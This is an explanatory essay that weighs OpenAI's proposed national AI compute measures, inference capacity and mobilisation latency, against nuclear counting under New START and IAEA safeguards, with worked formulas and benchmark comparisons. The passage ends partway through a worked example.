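# National AI compute and mobilisation speed as measures for arms control

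## What nuclear monitoring counts, and how AI compute differs

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, or the calculations those chips perform. Governments now treat it as part of national power, and some have begun to count it. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed two measures of a country's strength in AI. One is national inference compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality. The other is compute mobilisation latency, the time between a decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online.

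Nuclear arms control is the obvious model for using such numbers. American and Russian negotiators spent decades agreeing on how to count missiles and warheads. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil, keep running accounts of plutonium and uranium in most of the world's countries. Other writers have compared AI compute with these nuclear counts, though OpenAI's paper does not. How far the comparison holds depends on what the nuclear counts consist of.

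### Chips, operations and tokens

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training builds the model by feeding in text and other data and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, far too many for an ordinary processor to finish in a reasonable time. AI chips do thousands of them at once. Many of these chips descend from the graphics processing unit, which engineers designed for drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to about 2010 to 2012, when researchers first trained models on graphics processing units.

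A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition. Analysts measure the size of a computing job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format commonly used for training. Countries and companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts commonly convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. For example, a thousand chips that each have 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 count as 2,500 H100-equivalents.

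Peak speed flatters the hardware. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, from memory or from each other, and their utilisation (the share of potential output achieved in practice) is often below half. To see how the quantities fit together, take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which Sastry and colleagues give as an example of a regulatory threshold. On 100,000 H100s at a utilisation of 40%, the run takes

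10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

Inference produces tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. The number of FLOP needed per token varies, and is generally higher for bigger models, so the same chips can produce a large amount of mediocre text or a much smaller amount of good text.

### New START and the counting of warheads

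The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, from February 2018 each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either country from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly.

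The counting rules were partly a matter of convention. A missile counted as the number of re-entry vehicles actually on it (a re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead on its way back through the atmosphere). A bomber counted as one warhead although it can carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would have found nothing on the aircraft. Warheads in storage did not count. The figure of 1,550 therefore covered only the part of each arsenal that the two sides had agreed to make visible to each other.

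Monitoring under New START started from declarations. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States and Russia each had to declare twice a year how many warheads they had deployed in total, on land-based missiles, on submarine-based missiles, and at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. Between declarations, each side notified the other when a missile changed its status or location. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites to follow it. By the time of the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), the two governments had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier.

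Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, eight at sites that held only non-deployed systems and ten at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, the host declared the number of re-entry vehicles on every missile present, and the inspectors picked one missile to count for themselves. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were. Ten missiles a year is a small sample of a force of several hundred, but the State Department saw part of its value as deterrence, because a false declaration at any base risked exposure.

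The arrangement began to break down well before the treaty ended. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own data in return. American analysts then had to rely on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. Without Russian cooperation, analysts could rule out cheating large enough to alter the balance, but could not settle marginal cases. The department also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt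 about the exact number.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its central limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond before the deadline. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons. On the day the treaty expired, Donald Trump called for American experts to work on a modernised treaty instead of an extension. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) responded that "we've heard all this before".

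In November Trump met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the three declared they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. By December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Proposals for warhead-style counting of AI are therefore modelled on a regime that its members have let lapse.

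### Safeguards and the accounting of nuclear material

The IAEA counts nuclear material in any form, not weapons. Its unit is the significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a weapon cannot be excluded. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from critical masses.

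Specialists still dispute the values, although the physics has not changed since 1945. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be reduced by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to about 1 kg. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats this argument.

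Material accounting is the routine that applies the unit. In the sequence given by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a state first measures what its facilities receive, produce, ship and lose. It then sends the agency a declaration, and inspectors go and verify it. The IAEA itself describes these declarations as the basis of its verification work. The arithmetic is that of a warehouse:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

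Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, adds 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, then 1 kg, an eighth of a significant quantity, is unaccounted for, possibly because of theft, residue in the pipes or an imprecise scale. Measurement error is a bigger problem in larger plants. An error of 1% in a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

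The agency also has timeliness goals, because finding a discrepancy after the bomb exists is of little use. These goals depend on the estimated time to turn each material into weapon components, which is about seven to ten days for plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal, and three months to a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. The traditional goals are to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for weapon-usable material that has not been in a reactor, three months for such material inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal. The agency also does not always reach its goals. In 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 88% of 276 facilities with weapon-usable material and the timeliness goals at 85%, according to figures that the Foundation for Defense of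 Democracies (2017) took from the agency's reporting.

Breakout time applies the same thinking to a whole country. It is the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon. Analysts calculate it by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the capacity of the state's centrifuges. Most of the work is in the early stages, so a stock of partly enriched uranium greatly shortens the time. Breakout time doesn't include the additional time needed to build the weapon itself.

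All these accounts cover only what a state declares. Iraq ran an extensive covert weapon programme, partly close to the research sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). A second gap matters more for AI. The IAEA has never kept full accounts in the United States or China, the two countries that an agreement on AI compute would most need to cover. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accept safeguards under voluntary offers, and the agency's conclusions there extend only to selected facilities (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

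### Four things a useful count needs

This kind of count is useful to a security planner when there is a countable item, a meaningful threshold, a known conversion time and a way to check declarations.

Nuclear monitoring can count re-entry vehicles or kilograms of plutonium. Where physical counting would fail, negotiators can agree on a number instead, as they did when they counted each bomber as one warhead. In either case, they need a rule that gives both sides the same answer.

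A significant quantity matters as a threshold because it corresponds to roughly one bomb. The limit of 1,550 warheads corresponds less closely to any physical threshold, but it was valuable because it made each country's forces more predictable to the other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries planned their modernisation programmes on the assumption that the other would stay under the limits.

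A government that knows the conversion time can estimate how much warning it would have, so it does not have to treat every rumour as an emergency. For uranium, this is breakout time. For warheads, it is the time needed to load stored weapons. The Federation estimates that American crews could load bombers within days or weeks. Submarines would take many months because each has to return to port, and refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double.

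No inspectorate can watch everything, so a workable inspection system checks samples in a way that makes lying risky. It must also protect the host's secrets, or the host will refuse it. New START met both requirements with little burden by letting inspectors count re-entry vehicles under covers on selected missiles.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the uranium and AI chip supply chains in an appendix to their paper. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or weapon material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability. Both chains are long and expensive, and can be monitored at several points. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the uranium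 being processed.

The case for monitoring compute rests on chips being physical. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is in one place and its owner can keep others away from it. A large cluster of chips also draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Few companies can make chips. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company. In this respect, compute looks easier to monitor than nuclear technology.

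Sastry and colleagues also describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. Measuring and reporting are the easier tasks, but their claim about verification seems too confident, at least between rivals. In their own list of open research questions, they worry that on-site inspections to count chips might reveal other sensitive information, and that monitoring what the chips are doing is probably too intrusive for international use with current techniques. Later proposals for inspecting data centres try to address these problems.

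*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which it calls the linchpin of atomic power because states that secured it could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. The paper therefore proposes "compute security", a policy of knowing reliably where high-end chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. The policy would rely on shipment monitoring, chip inventories, and features in the chips that report their location. This is closer to nuclear export controls than to New START. Between the great powers, the paper relies mainly on deterrence.

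However, they also claim that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, making chips a source of economic power. If they are right, a limit on chips would be less like a limit on warheads and more like a limit on the size of a country's workforce, which no government has ever been willing to negotiate. As chips become more important, there would be more reason to count them, but governments would be less likely to agree to a cap.

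The idea of a register is older than either paper. A database of the world's computing resources was suggested in 2018. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being one of the first writers to point out, that same year, the importance of compute for governing AI. Their catalogue of possible policies includes a more developed version of the database, an international registry of AI chips.

### Where the comparison breaks down

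Some of the differences are technical. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders, and inspectors have no equivalent of the instruments they use to match a uranium sample to its paperwork. Serial numbers and tamper-proof seals might fill part of this gap. The more serious differences concern what even a perfectly accurate chip count would mean.

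Most AI chips have civilian uses, and the military ones look the same. An inspector can infer a good deal about the purpose of uranium enriched to 90%, but very little about the purpose of 50,000 AI chips, which could run simulations for a drug company and plan supply routes for an army on the same day. No number of chips corresponds to one weapon, so compute has no equivalent of a significant quantity. Conversion time also depends on different things. Uranium has to be enriched in centrifuges before it is dangerous, which takes time whatever a government decides. A data centre can switch from one program to another in hours or less, and the remaining delays come mostly from contracts, laws and the secure handling of data.

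Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used by someone in another country. A firm in Singapore, for example, can rent chips in Texas and use them over the internet. A national total can therefore mean the chips on a country's territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its residents can use, and these totals may differ widely. A rule that counted only one of them would give companies a reason to move. Sastry and colleagues warn that certain compute controls can cause such "regulatory flight", and that customers may prefer the providers least able to monitor them.

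Nuclear inventories also stay accurate for longer than chip inventories. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an inventory from 1990 is still informative. New generations of AI chips arrive every year or two, and companies commonly write the old ones off over five or six, so a declaration that nobody updates would be misleading within a couple of years. Conversion into H100-equivalents corrects for differences in speed, but somebody still has to establish which old chips are running, which are in storage and which have gone to another buyer. Hendrycks and colleagues list the verified decommissioning of obsolete chips among the hard problems of compute security.

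Software is probably the most awkward difference for a fixed threshold, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. If improvements halved the requirement every year, the 29-day training run described earlier would take about a week on the same chips two years later, and inspectors would have seen no change. Sastry and colleagues accept that progress in hardware and software will erode many controls on compute, and they recommend reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. The IAEA can tolerate an eightfold dispute over its significant quantity because the true figure is fixed, whereas the compute needed for a given capability changes as algorithms improve.

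Even a perfect record of training chips would also not show the spread of trained models whose weights are public. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing a bomb's design has often not been enough to build one, because the material is the bottleneck. But once a model's weights are public, a person with moderate expertise can skip the training and needs only the much smaller amount of compute required to run it.

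Inference differs from a stockpile in a more basic way, because it is a flow. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour's output is lost. A country can store chips and models, but it cannot stockpile a year's worth of answers for a crisis, because most of the questions do not exist yet. Electricity supply is a closer parallel than a warhead stockpile. Grid operators care about how much power they can deliver continuously and how quickly they can redirect it when something goes wrong, and OpenAI's two measures cover much the same things for a country's chips.

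## National inference compute, OpenAI's proposed measure of capacity

OpenAI's two measures come from *AI and International Security* by Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Josh Achiam, which the company published on 6 February 2026. Pruet and his co-authors interviewed former American officials, retired generals and directors of national laboratories about how AI might change relations between countries. In discussing the resources behind national power, they ask how differences in countries' AI computing capacity affect differences in their power. More concretely, they ask whether a country with ten times the AI computing of its adversary could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

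The paper leaves the question open, and notes that a country could also weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. It suggests that tracking some simple metrics may be valuable in the meantime. National inference compute would be "the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model tokens", or some other measure of useful output, "at a given quality". The paper contains nothing more on how to measure it. It gives no formula, no figure for any country, and no method for one government to check another's number.

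The comparison with nuclear stockpiles comes from a commentator, Robbin Laird (2026), in an article also called *AI and International Security*. He complained that nobody has established metrics for the two quantities comparable to the way governments monitor stockpiles. (Laird also lists OpenAI's chief economist among the paper's authors, but he was one of the interviewees.)

OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments seeing compute as a national resource. Its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) presented Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project, as a national security capability. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company was looking at about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a "strategic national reserve of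 computing power". Altman said the reserve should benefit the government, not private companies, and that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. But another OpenAI executive had suggested a government guarantee for the financing, then restated the idea more vaguely after criticism (Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*).

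Three months after the paper, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress that compute is the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future. He asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators under government control, and cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a precedent. This is a good reason for governments to choose the measure's inputs themselves, since the result depends mostly on them, though it doesn't make the measure wrong.

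### From a definition to a number

The formula below is one way to make the definition calculable. It is a construction from OpenAI's wording and does not come from OpenAI or any other source. For each type of chip, multiply four quantities, then add up the results:

national inference compute = Σ (N × a × u × r)

- N is the number of chips of that type.
- a is the share of them that have power and are free for inference.
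- u is their utilisation.
- r is the number of tokens per second that one such chip produces on a reference model that meets a stated quality and response time.

The share a excludes chips in warehouses, chips waiting for a grid connection and chips busy with training. Estimates of how much capacity goes to training differ. *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, a technical supplement to a model of AI competition, puts training at nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity and expects that share to fall. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites older company figures showing that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI's wording allows both a low and a high value of a, because a country "can" deliver more tokens than it does if it stops training.

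The utilisation factor u covers only losses outside the benchmark, such as quiet hours and broken machines. The benchmark output r is measured, so it already includes the time a chip spends waiting for data. Using the usual measure of utilisation, the share of peak speed a chip achieves, would subtract the same losses twice.

Now take an invented country with five million chips of a single type, half of them powered and free for inference, at a utilisation of 60% and 1,000 tokens per second each:

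5,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 1.5 billion tokens per second,

or about 130 trillion tokens a day.

The 1,000 is invented too, but it is a reasonable value for chips of the H100's generation. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, includes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. On that model, Nvidia reported 1,253 tokens per second per chip for that generation when the chips processed a batch of requests with no limit on response time, and 556 when they had to answer requests as they arrived. MLCommons has not verified either result, and Nvidia calculated the per-chip figures itself by dividing a whole system's output by its number of chips.

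For comparison, Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. They say that with the most sophisticated current reasoning models, these chips could produce in a day several times the text of all books ever written. They don't say how much text all those books contain. If there are 150 million books of 100,000 tokens each (about 75,000 words), they total 15 trillion tokens, and the invented country produces nearly nine times that in a day. If the true total were twice as large, the country would still produce more than four times the text of all books in a day.

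If "several times" means between three and ten, the claim implies, on the same assumption, that each of the five million chips produces about 100 to 350 tokens per second, averaged over the whole fleet. The example's average is 300, after the discounts for idle and unavailable chips, so the claim is plausible for a model about as demanding as DeepSeek-R1. It is harder to judge for OpenAI's best models, because the paper gives no output per chip for them. Pruet and colleagues add that output on this scale does not yet change the foundations of a country's power, either because AI is not capable enough or because nobody has found the right methods.

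It would be simpler to skip the benchmarks and start from FLOP, since governments are more likely to know the peak speed of their chips. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the standard approximation for the work behind one token:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × weights + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

The first term is one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The second is the computation that relates each new token to the text before it, so it grows with the length of that text. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, so its first term is about 44 billion FLOP per token. Based on that term alone, an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second should produce about 23,000 tokens per second.

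No H100 comes near its theoretical throughput, because memory cannot supply data fast enough. The supplement on AI sovereignty assumes that this bottleneck leaves 10% of the theoretical compute usable, which gives about 2,300 tokens per second, but its possible range is 1% to 30%, or 230 to 6,800 tokens per second. Measured output is a much better starting point, provided that someone has measured the right thing.

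### How the choice of benchmark changes the ranking

The choice of reference model has the most obvious effect on the total. Nvidia lists a record of 18,370 tokens per second per chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its more recent Blackwell Ultra chips reached 5,842 on DeepSeek-R1 in the same round of benchmarks. If every chip in the invented country matched the Llama record, the country's total would rise from 1.5 billion to 27.6 billion tokens per second, but a much weaker model would be producing the text.

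Response time matters even more. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. The more users share it, the more tokens the chip produces in total, but the longer each user waits for the next one. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a configuration from August 2026 in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per chip from about 5,900 to 200. A national total that does not state the speed can therefore be wrong by a factor of about 30.

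If all chips slowed down in the same proportion, the ranking of countries would survive, but they don't. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* compares two chips on a large open model: Nvidia's GB300, which comes in racks of 72 linked chips, and AMD's MI355X. Give country A a million GB300s and country B ten million MI355Xs, with the same availability and utilisation in both. Before those discounts, the totals are:

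| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Country A (tokens per second) | Country B (tokens per second) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 10.3 billion | 13.9 billion | B, by 34% |
| 82 | 8.0 billion | 7.0 billion | A, by 14% |
| 116 | 4.6 billion | 2.6 billion | A, by 76% |

Country B has ten times as many chips in both rows. It leads if the output is for work such as overnight document analysis, but falls behind if officers or software agents need quick answers. A government would therefore have to decide what it wants the tokens for before it could say which country is ahead.

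Memory can also reverse a ranking. A chip stores working data for every conversation it is serving, and this data grows with the length of the text, so a chip with more memory can handle more long conversations at once. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) found that the AMD chip's median throughput was 1.30 times that of Nvidia's B200 on one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, but only 0.86 times on another, Kimi-K2.6. With many users and long texts, the AMD chip's throughput was up to 1.96 times the B200's, which Signal65 attributes to the AMD chip's larger memory. Signal65 worked with industry on the report, so the exact ratios are somewhat suspect. Still, the same AMD chip produced about twice as much as the B200 in one of Signal65's tests and less than a seventeenth as much as a closely related Nvidia chip in SemiAnalysis's test. The tests differed in the model, the software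 and the links between chips, all of which would also differ between countries.

Software can also change the total quickly. According to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, the output of a GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from about 2,200 tokens per second in April 2026 to about 11,200 in June, at roughly the same speed for each user. Part of the gain came from a technique that lets the model draft several tokens at a time. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports gains of up to 2.7 times from software alone between two rounds of testing. If a treaty had capped a country's inference compute at double its April level, a country with these chips could have exceeded the cap by June without buying anything or intending to exceed it.

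A treaty could get around this by freezing r, the output per chip, at an agreed value for each type of chip, just as New START counted every bomber as one warhead. The total would then be a weighted count of chips. It would be less informative about actual output, but it would be stable, and two governments could agree on it. They would first need figures for all the chips that matter. The MLPerf round of April 2026 covered accelerators from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, but not from Huawei, whose chips a count of China would have to include. Kim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google did not submit its current chip and AMD did not submit results for DeepSeek-R1.

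The choice of reference model is political. Both countries must be able to run and inspect the model, which in practice means its weights must be public, though the best American models are private. A test on DeepSeek's model would measure how well American chips run a Chinese model, but not any advantage a country gets from better models of its own.

### Why tokens are a poor unit

A token is a less uniform unit than a kilogram of plutonium, which is the same amount in Russia as in France. Models split text differently, so the same page can come to a different number of tokens. The compute needed to process a token also depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, as the formula from Ellis-Mohr and colleagues shows. A token's value depends on what the model can do with it.

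Reasoning models make this worse. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the user may see only the last few lines. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that are impossible with little reasoning become possible with enough of it, so the extra tokens are often useful. But a model that needs 20,000 tokens for an answer scores ten times as high on a token count as a model that finds the same answer in 2,000, even though it isn't ten times as useful.

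OpenAI's definition allows for "other measures of useful output", and the natural candidate is completed tasks. If the failures are easy to recognise and discard:

correct answers per second = tokens per second × success rate ÷ tokens per attempt

With the earlier figure of 1.5 billion tokens per second, a country could run either of two hypothetical models. The terse model uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and solves half of a set of easy problems, which gives 375,000 correct answers per second. The thorough model uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and solves 90%, which gives 67,500. On a set of hard problems, the terse model solves 1% and the thorough model solves 50%, so the thorough model gives more correct answers per second, 37,500 compared with 7,500. Counting completed tasks is better than counting tokens, but people would then have to agree on which tasks to count.

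The choice of tasks matters less if AI abilities rise together, because one quality threshold can then stand in for many, and almost any reasonable set of tasks will rank countries in the same order. Pruet and colleagues report that improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive at the same time, which supports using a single threshold. They also describe "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cyber security. An average across tasks would hide these narrow abilities, which may be the ones that matter to a defence ministry.

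OpenAI's measure is also ambiguous about whether to count input tokens as well as output tokens, though the word "deliver" suggests output only. The choice matters because some tasks, such as summarising a long document, use mostly input tokens. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that one DeepSeek fleet could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, but that figure includes prompts, documents and conversation history.

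Even specialist benchmarks can leave unclear whether a token count includes the prompt. SemiAnalysis reports that an eight-chip system serving one user at a time writes 340 tokens per second and has a total throughput of 160 tokens per second per chip. The system writes only about 43 tokens per second per chip, so the total must include prompt tokens. The prompts in that test were about eight times as long as the answers. At that ratio, a country that counted both would report nine times the output of an identical country that counted only answers. It is also unclear whether the token totals that China publishes include prompts.

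In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring national AI power by the computing available to run AI, in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ FLOP per second), rather than by tokens. They would separately count how many leading models a country has in the latest generation, the last three generations and overall. They compare this to air power, where a few modern fighters can beat a larger number of old ones. Keeping quality and quantity apart is less misleading than multiplying them together, and chips are easier to count than tokens. But without a way to weigh quality against quantity, these measures can't show whether a country with more computing and fewer good models is ahead or behind.

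### Gross Domestic Intelligence

A rival measure from Stanford does multiply them. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, define

GDI = intelligence per watt × the smaller of PA and PC

where PA is the electrical power that can reach AI workloads and PC is the power that the country's chips would draw if they all ran flat out. Intelligence per watt is the amount of useful model behaviour for each unit of power, at a fixed response time. It improves with better chips and with better models.

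The measure is useful because it takes the smaller of the power a country's chips could draw and the power its grid can deliver. If the chips could draw 8 gigawatts and the grid can deliver 6, a quarter of the chips stand idle and more chips would add nothing. The share of chips that have power is part of the share a in the earlier formula. If 75% of the chips have power and two-thirds of those are free for inference, a is 0.5, as in the worked example. Dunnmon and colleagues think the United States is short of grid connections, while China has plenty of power but is short of advanced chips. If they are right, counting chips would overstate US capacity and counting power stations would overstate China's.

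Intelligence per watt is harder to define precisely than anything in the token formula. It has no natural unit. In their calculations, the authors treat GDI as proportional to the number of queries answered, which again requires choosing a model and queries.

Their main claim is that Americans already own a large reserve of capacity in their laptops and desktops. Many recent machines contain chips that can run small AI models, and these sit idle for most of the day. Using them would add 30–40% to the country's usable inference capacity, the authors say, with no new data centres. The arithmetic is simple. They assume 14 million data-centre chips at about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second each, and 70 million suitable personal computers at about 150 trillion each:

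(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) = 37.5%

The 70 million consists of about 40 million Macs, 20 to 25 million computers with Nvidia graphics chips and 10 to 15 million other recent machines. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, scaled down from market research and company statements. The result is sensitive to the inputs. At 100 trillion operations per computer, which is also consistent with the evidence, the addition falls to 25%. If the country had only five million data-centre chips, as OpenAI roughly estimates, the same computers would add 105%.

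Operations per second are also the wrong thing to compare. SemiAnalysis explains that the speed of generating tokens depends mostly on how fast a chip can read from memory, and data centres get their high output by serving many users each time they read the model's weights. A laptop normally serves only its owner, so laptops would probably add well under 37.5% to token output, even if every owner took part.

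Dunnmon and colleagues also claim that GDI would rise by two to four times, far more than the extra hardware could explain. The gain relies on sending easy questions to small models. They report that models with up to 20 billion weights, small enough for a good laptop, correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries (one question and one answer). They assume that the small model needs about a sixth of the computing of the large one. If software sends each question to the right model, laptops handle most of the questions and data centres handle the rest. They calculate gains of 2.1 to 3.2 times, depending on how accurately the software sorts the questions.

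But data centres can run small models too. On the same assumptions, a data centre that sorted its questions perfectly between small and large models would need 0.113 + 0.887 ÷ 6.1, or about 26%, of the computing it needs when it sends everything to the large model. It could therefore answer almost four times as many questions without using any laptops. Most of the gain in GDI thus comes from using a smaller model where one will do, which amounts to changing the reference model in the token formula.

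The evidence also covers only single questions. Dunnmon and colleagues accept that the hardest queries still need large models in data centres, and their figures do not cover long tasks in which a model plans, uses tools and corrects itself over many steps. In a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from real sessions with coding agents, the median input is 140,000 tokens long. A laptop running a small model would struggle just to hold that much input in memory. Scientific research and military planning, the uses that first interested OpenAI in national compute, are much closer to these long tasks than to single questions.

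## Compute mobilisation latency, OpenAI's proposed measure of speed

Compute mobilisation latency, the second measure Pruet and colleagues propose, would be the time between a government's decision to put computing to national use and the capacity coming online. They propose it because a nation might have a big advantage in decentralised computing that would be of little help in a crisis against an adversary whose computing is better integrated with its military and intelligence services.

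The 70 million personal computers that Dunnmon and colleagues count towards American capacity are an extreme example. The government would need their owners' cooperation to use them and could not put secret data on them. A hundred thousand chips in one guarded building would be far more useful to the military.

The definition doesn't specify how much capacity has to be online, or what "online" means. A ministry could claim a latency of one hour by switching on a single rack of chips. A latency figure is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a quantity of compute and a group of users, for example 100,000 H100-equivalents available to military analysts within 30 days. It also makes sense to measure the time until those analysts are getting reliable output, since they can't use a chip that has power but isn't connected to them.

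### Steps from decision to output

A government can redirect existing computers or build new ones. Redirecting probably takes days or weeks and building takes months or years, so a single figure that combined them would not show how long either takes.

Redirection has roughly five steps. They are not in OpenAI's paper, which doesn't break the delay down.

- Legal authority: someone with the power to do so orders a company to hand over capacity, or the company agrees to.
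- Clearing: the company stops or moves its customers' work. Stopping a program takes minutes, but some of the customers may be hospitals or banks, and somebody has to decide who loses service.
- Connection: engineers link the site to a government network. Secret work needs approved encryption equipment, controlled rooms and staff with security clearances, all of which are slow to arrange from nothing.
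- Transfer: the models and data move to the site.
- Testing: the users check that the system works for their task.

The data slows the transfer far more than the model does. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte and takes about 13 minutes to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. An archive of satellite images might be a thousand times as large and would take more than nine days.

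Clearing, connection and transfer can mostly happen at the same time, so only the slowest of them counts:

latency = authority + the longest of (clearing, connection, transfer) + testing

Suppose authority takes 2 days, the parallel steps of clearing customers, connection and transfer take 3, 21 and 5 days, and testing takes 7. The latency is 2 + 21 + 7 = 30 days. If the government had installed the secure connection beforehand, so that activating it took one day, the latency would be 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 days. The connection would be 20 days faster but the latency only 16 days shorter, because the transfer would then be the slowest parallel step. Clearing customers faster would not shorten the latency in either case.

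The formula assumes that different people do the parallel steps. If the same small team of cleared engineers had to do all three, their durations would add up and the latency would be 38 days, or 18 with the prepared connection.

### Why speed and size belong together

Take a large state that can produce 10 units of AI output a day, starting 30 days after its decision, and a small state that can produce 1 unit a day after 3 days. By day 30 the small state has produced 27 units and the large state none. Their totals are equal when

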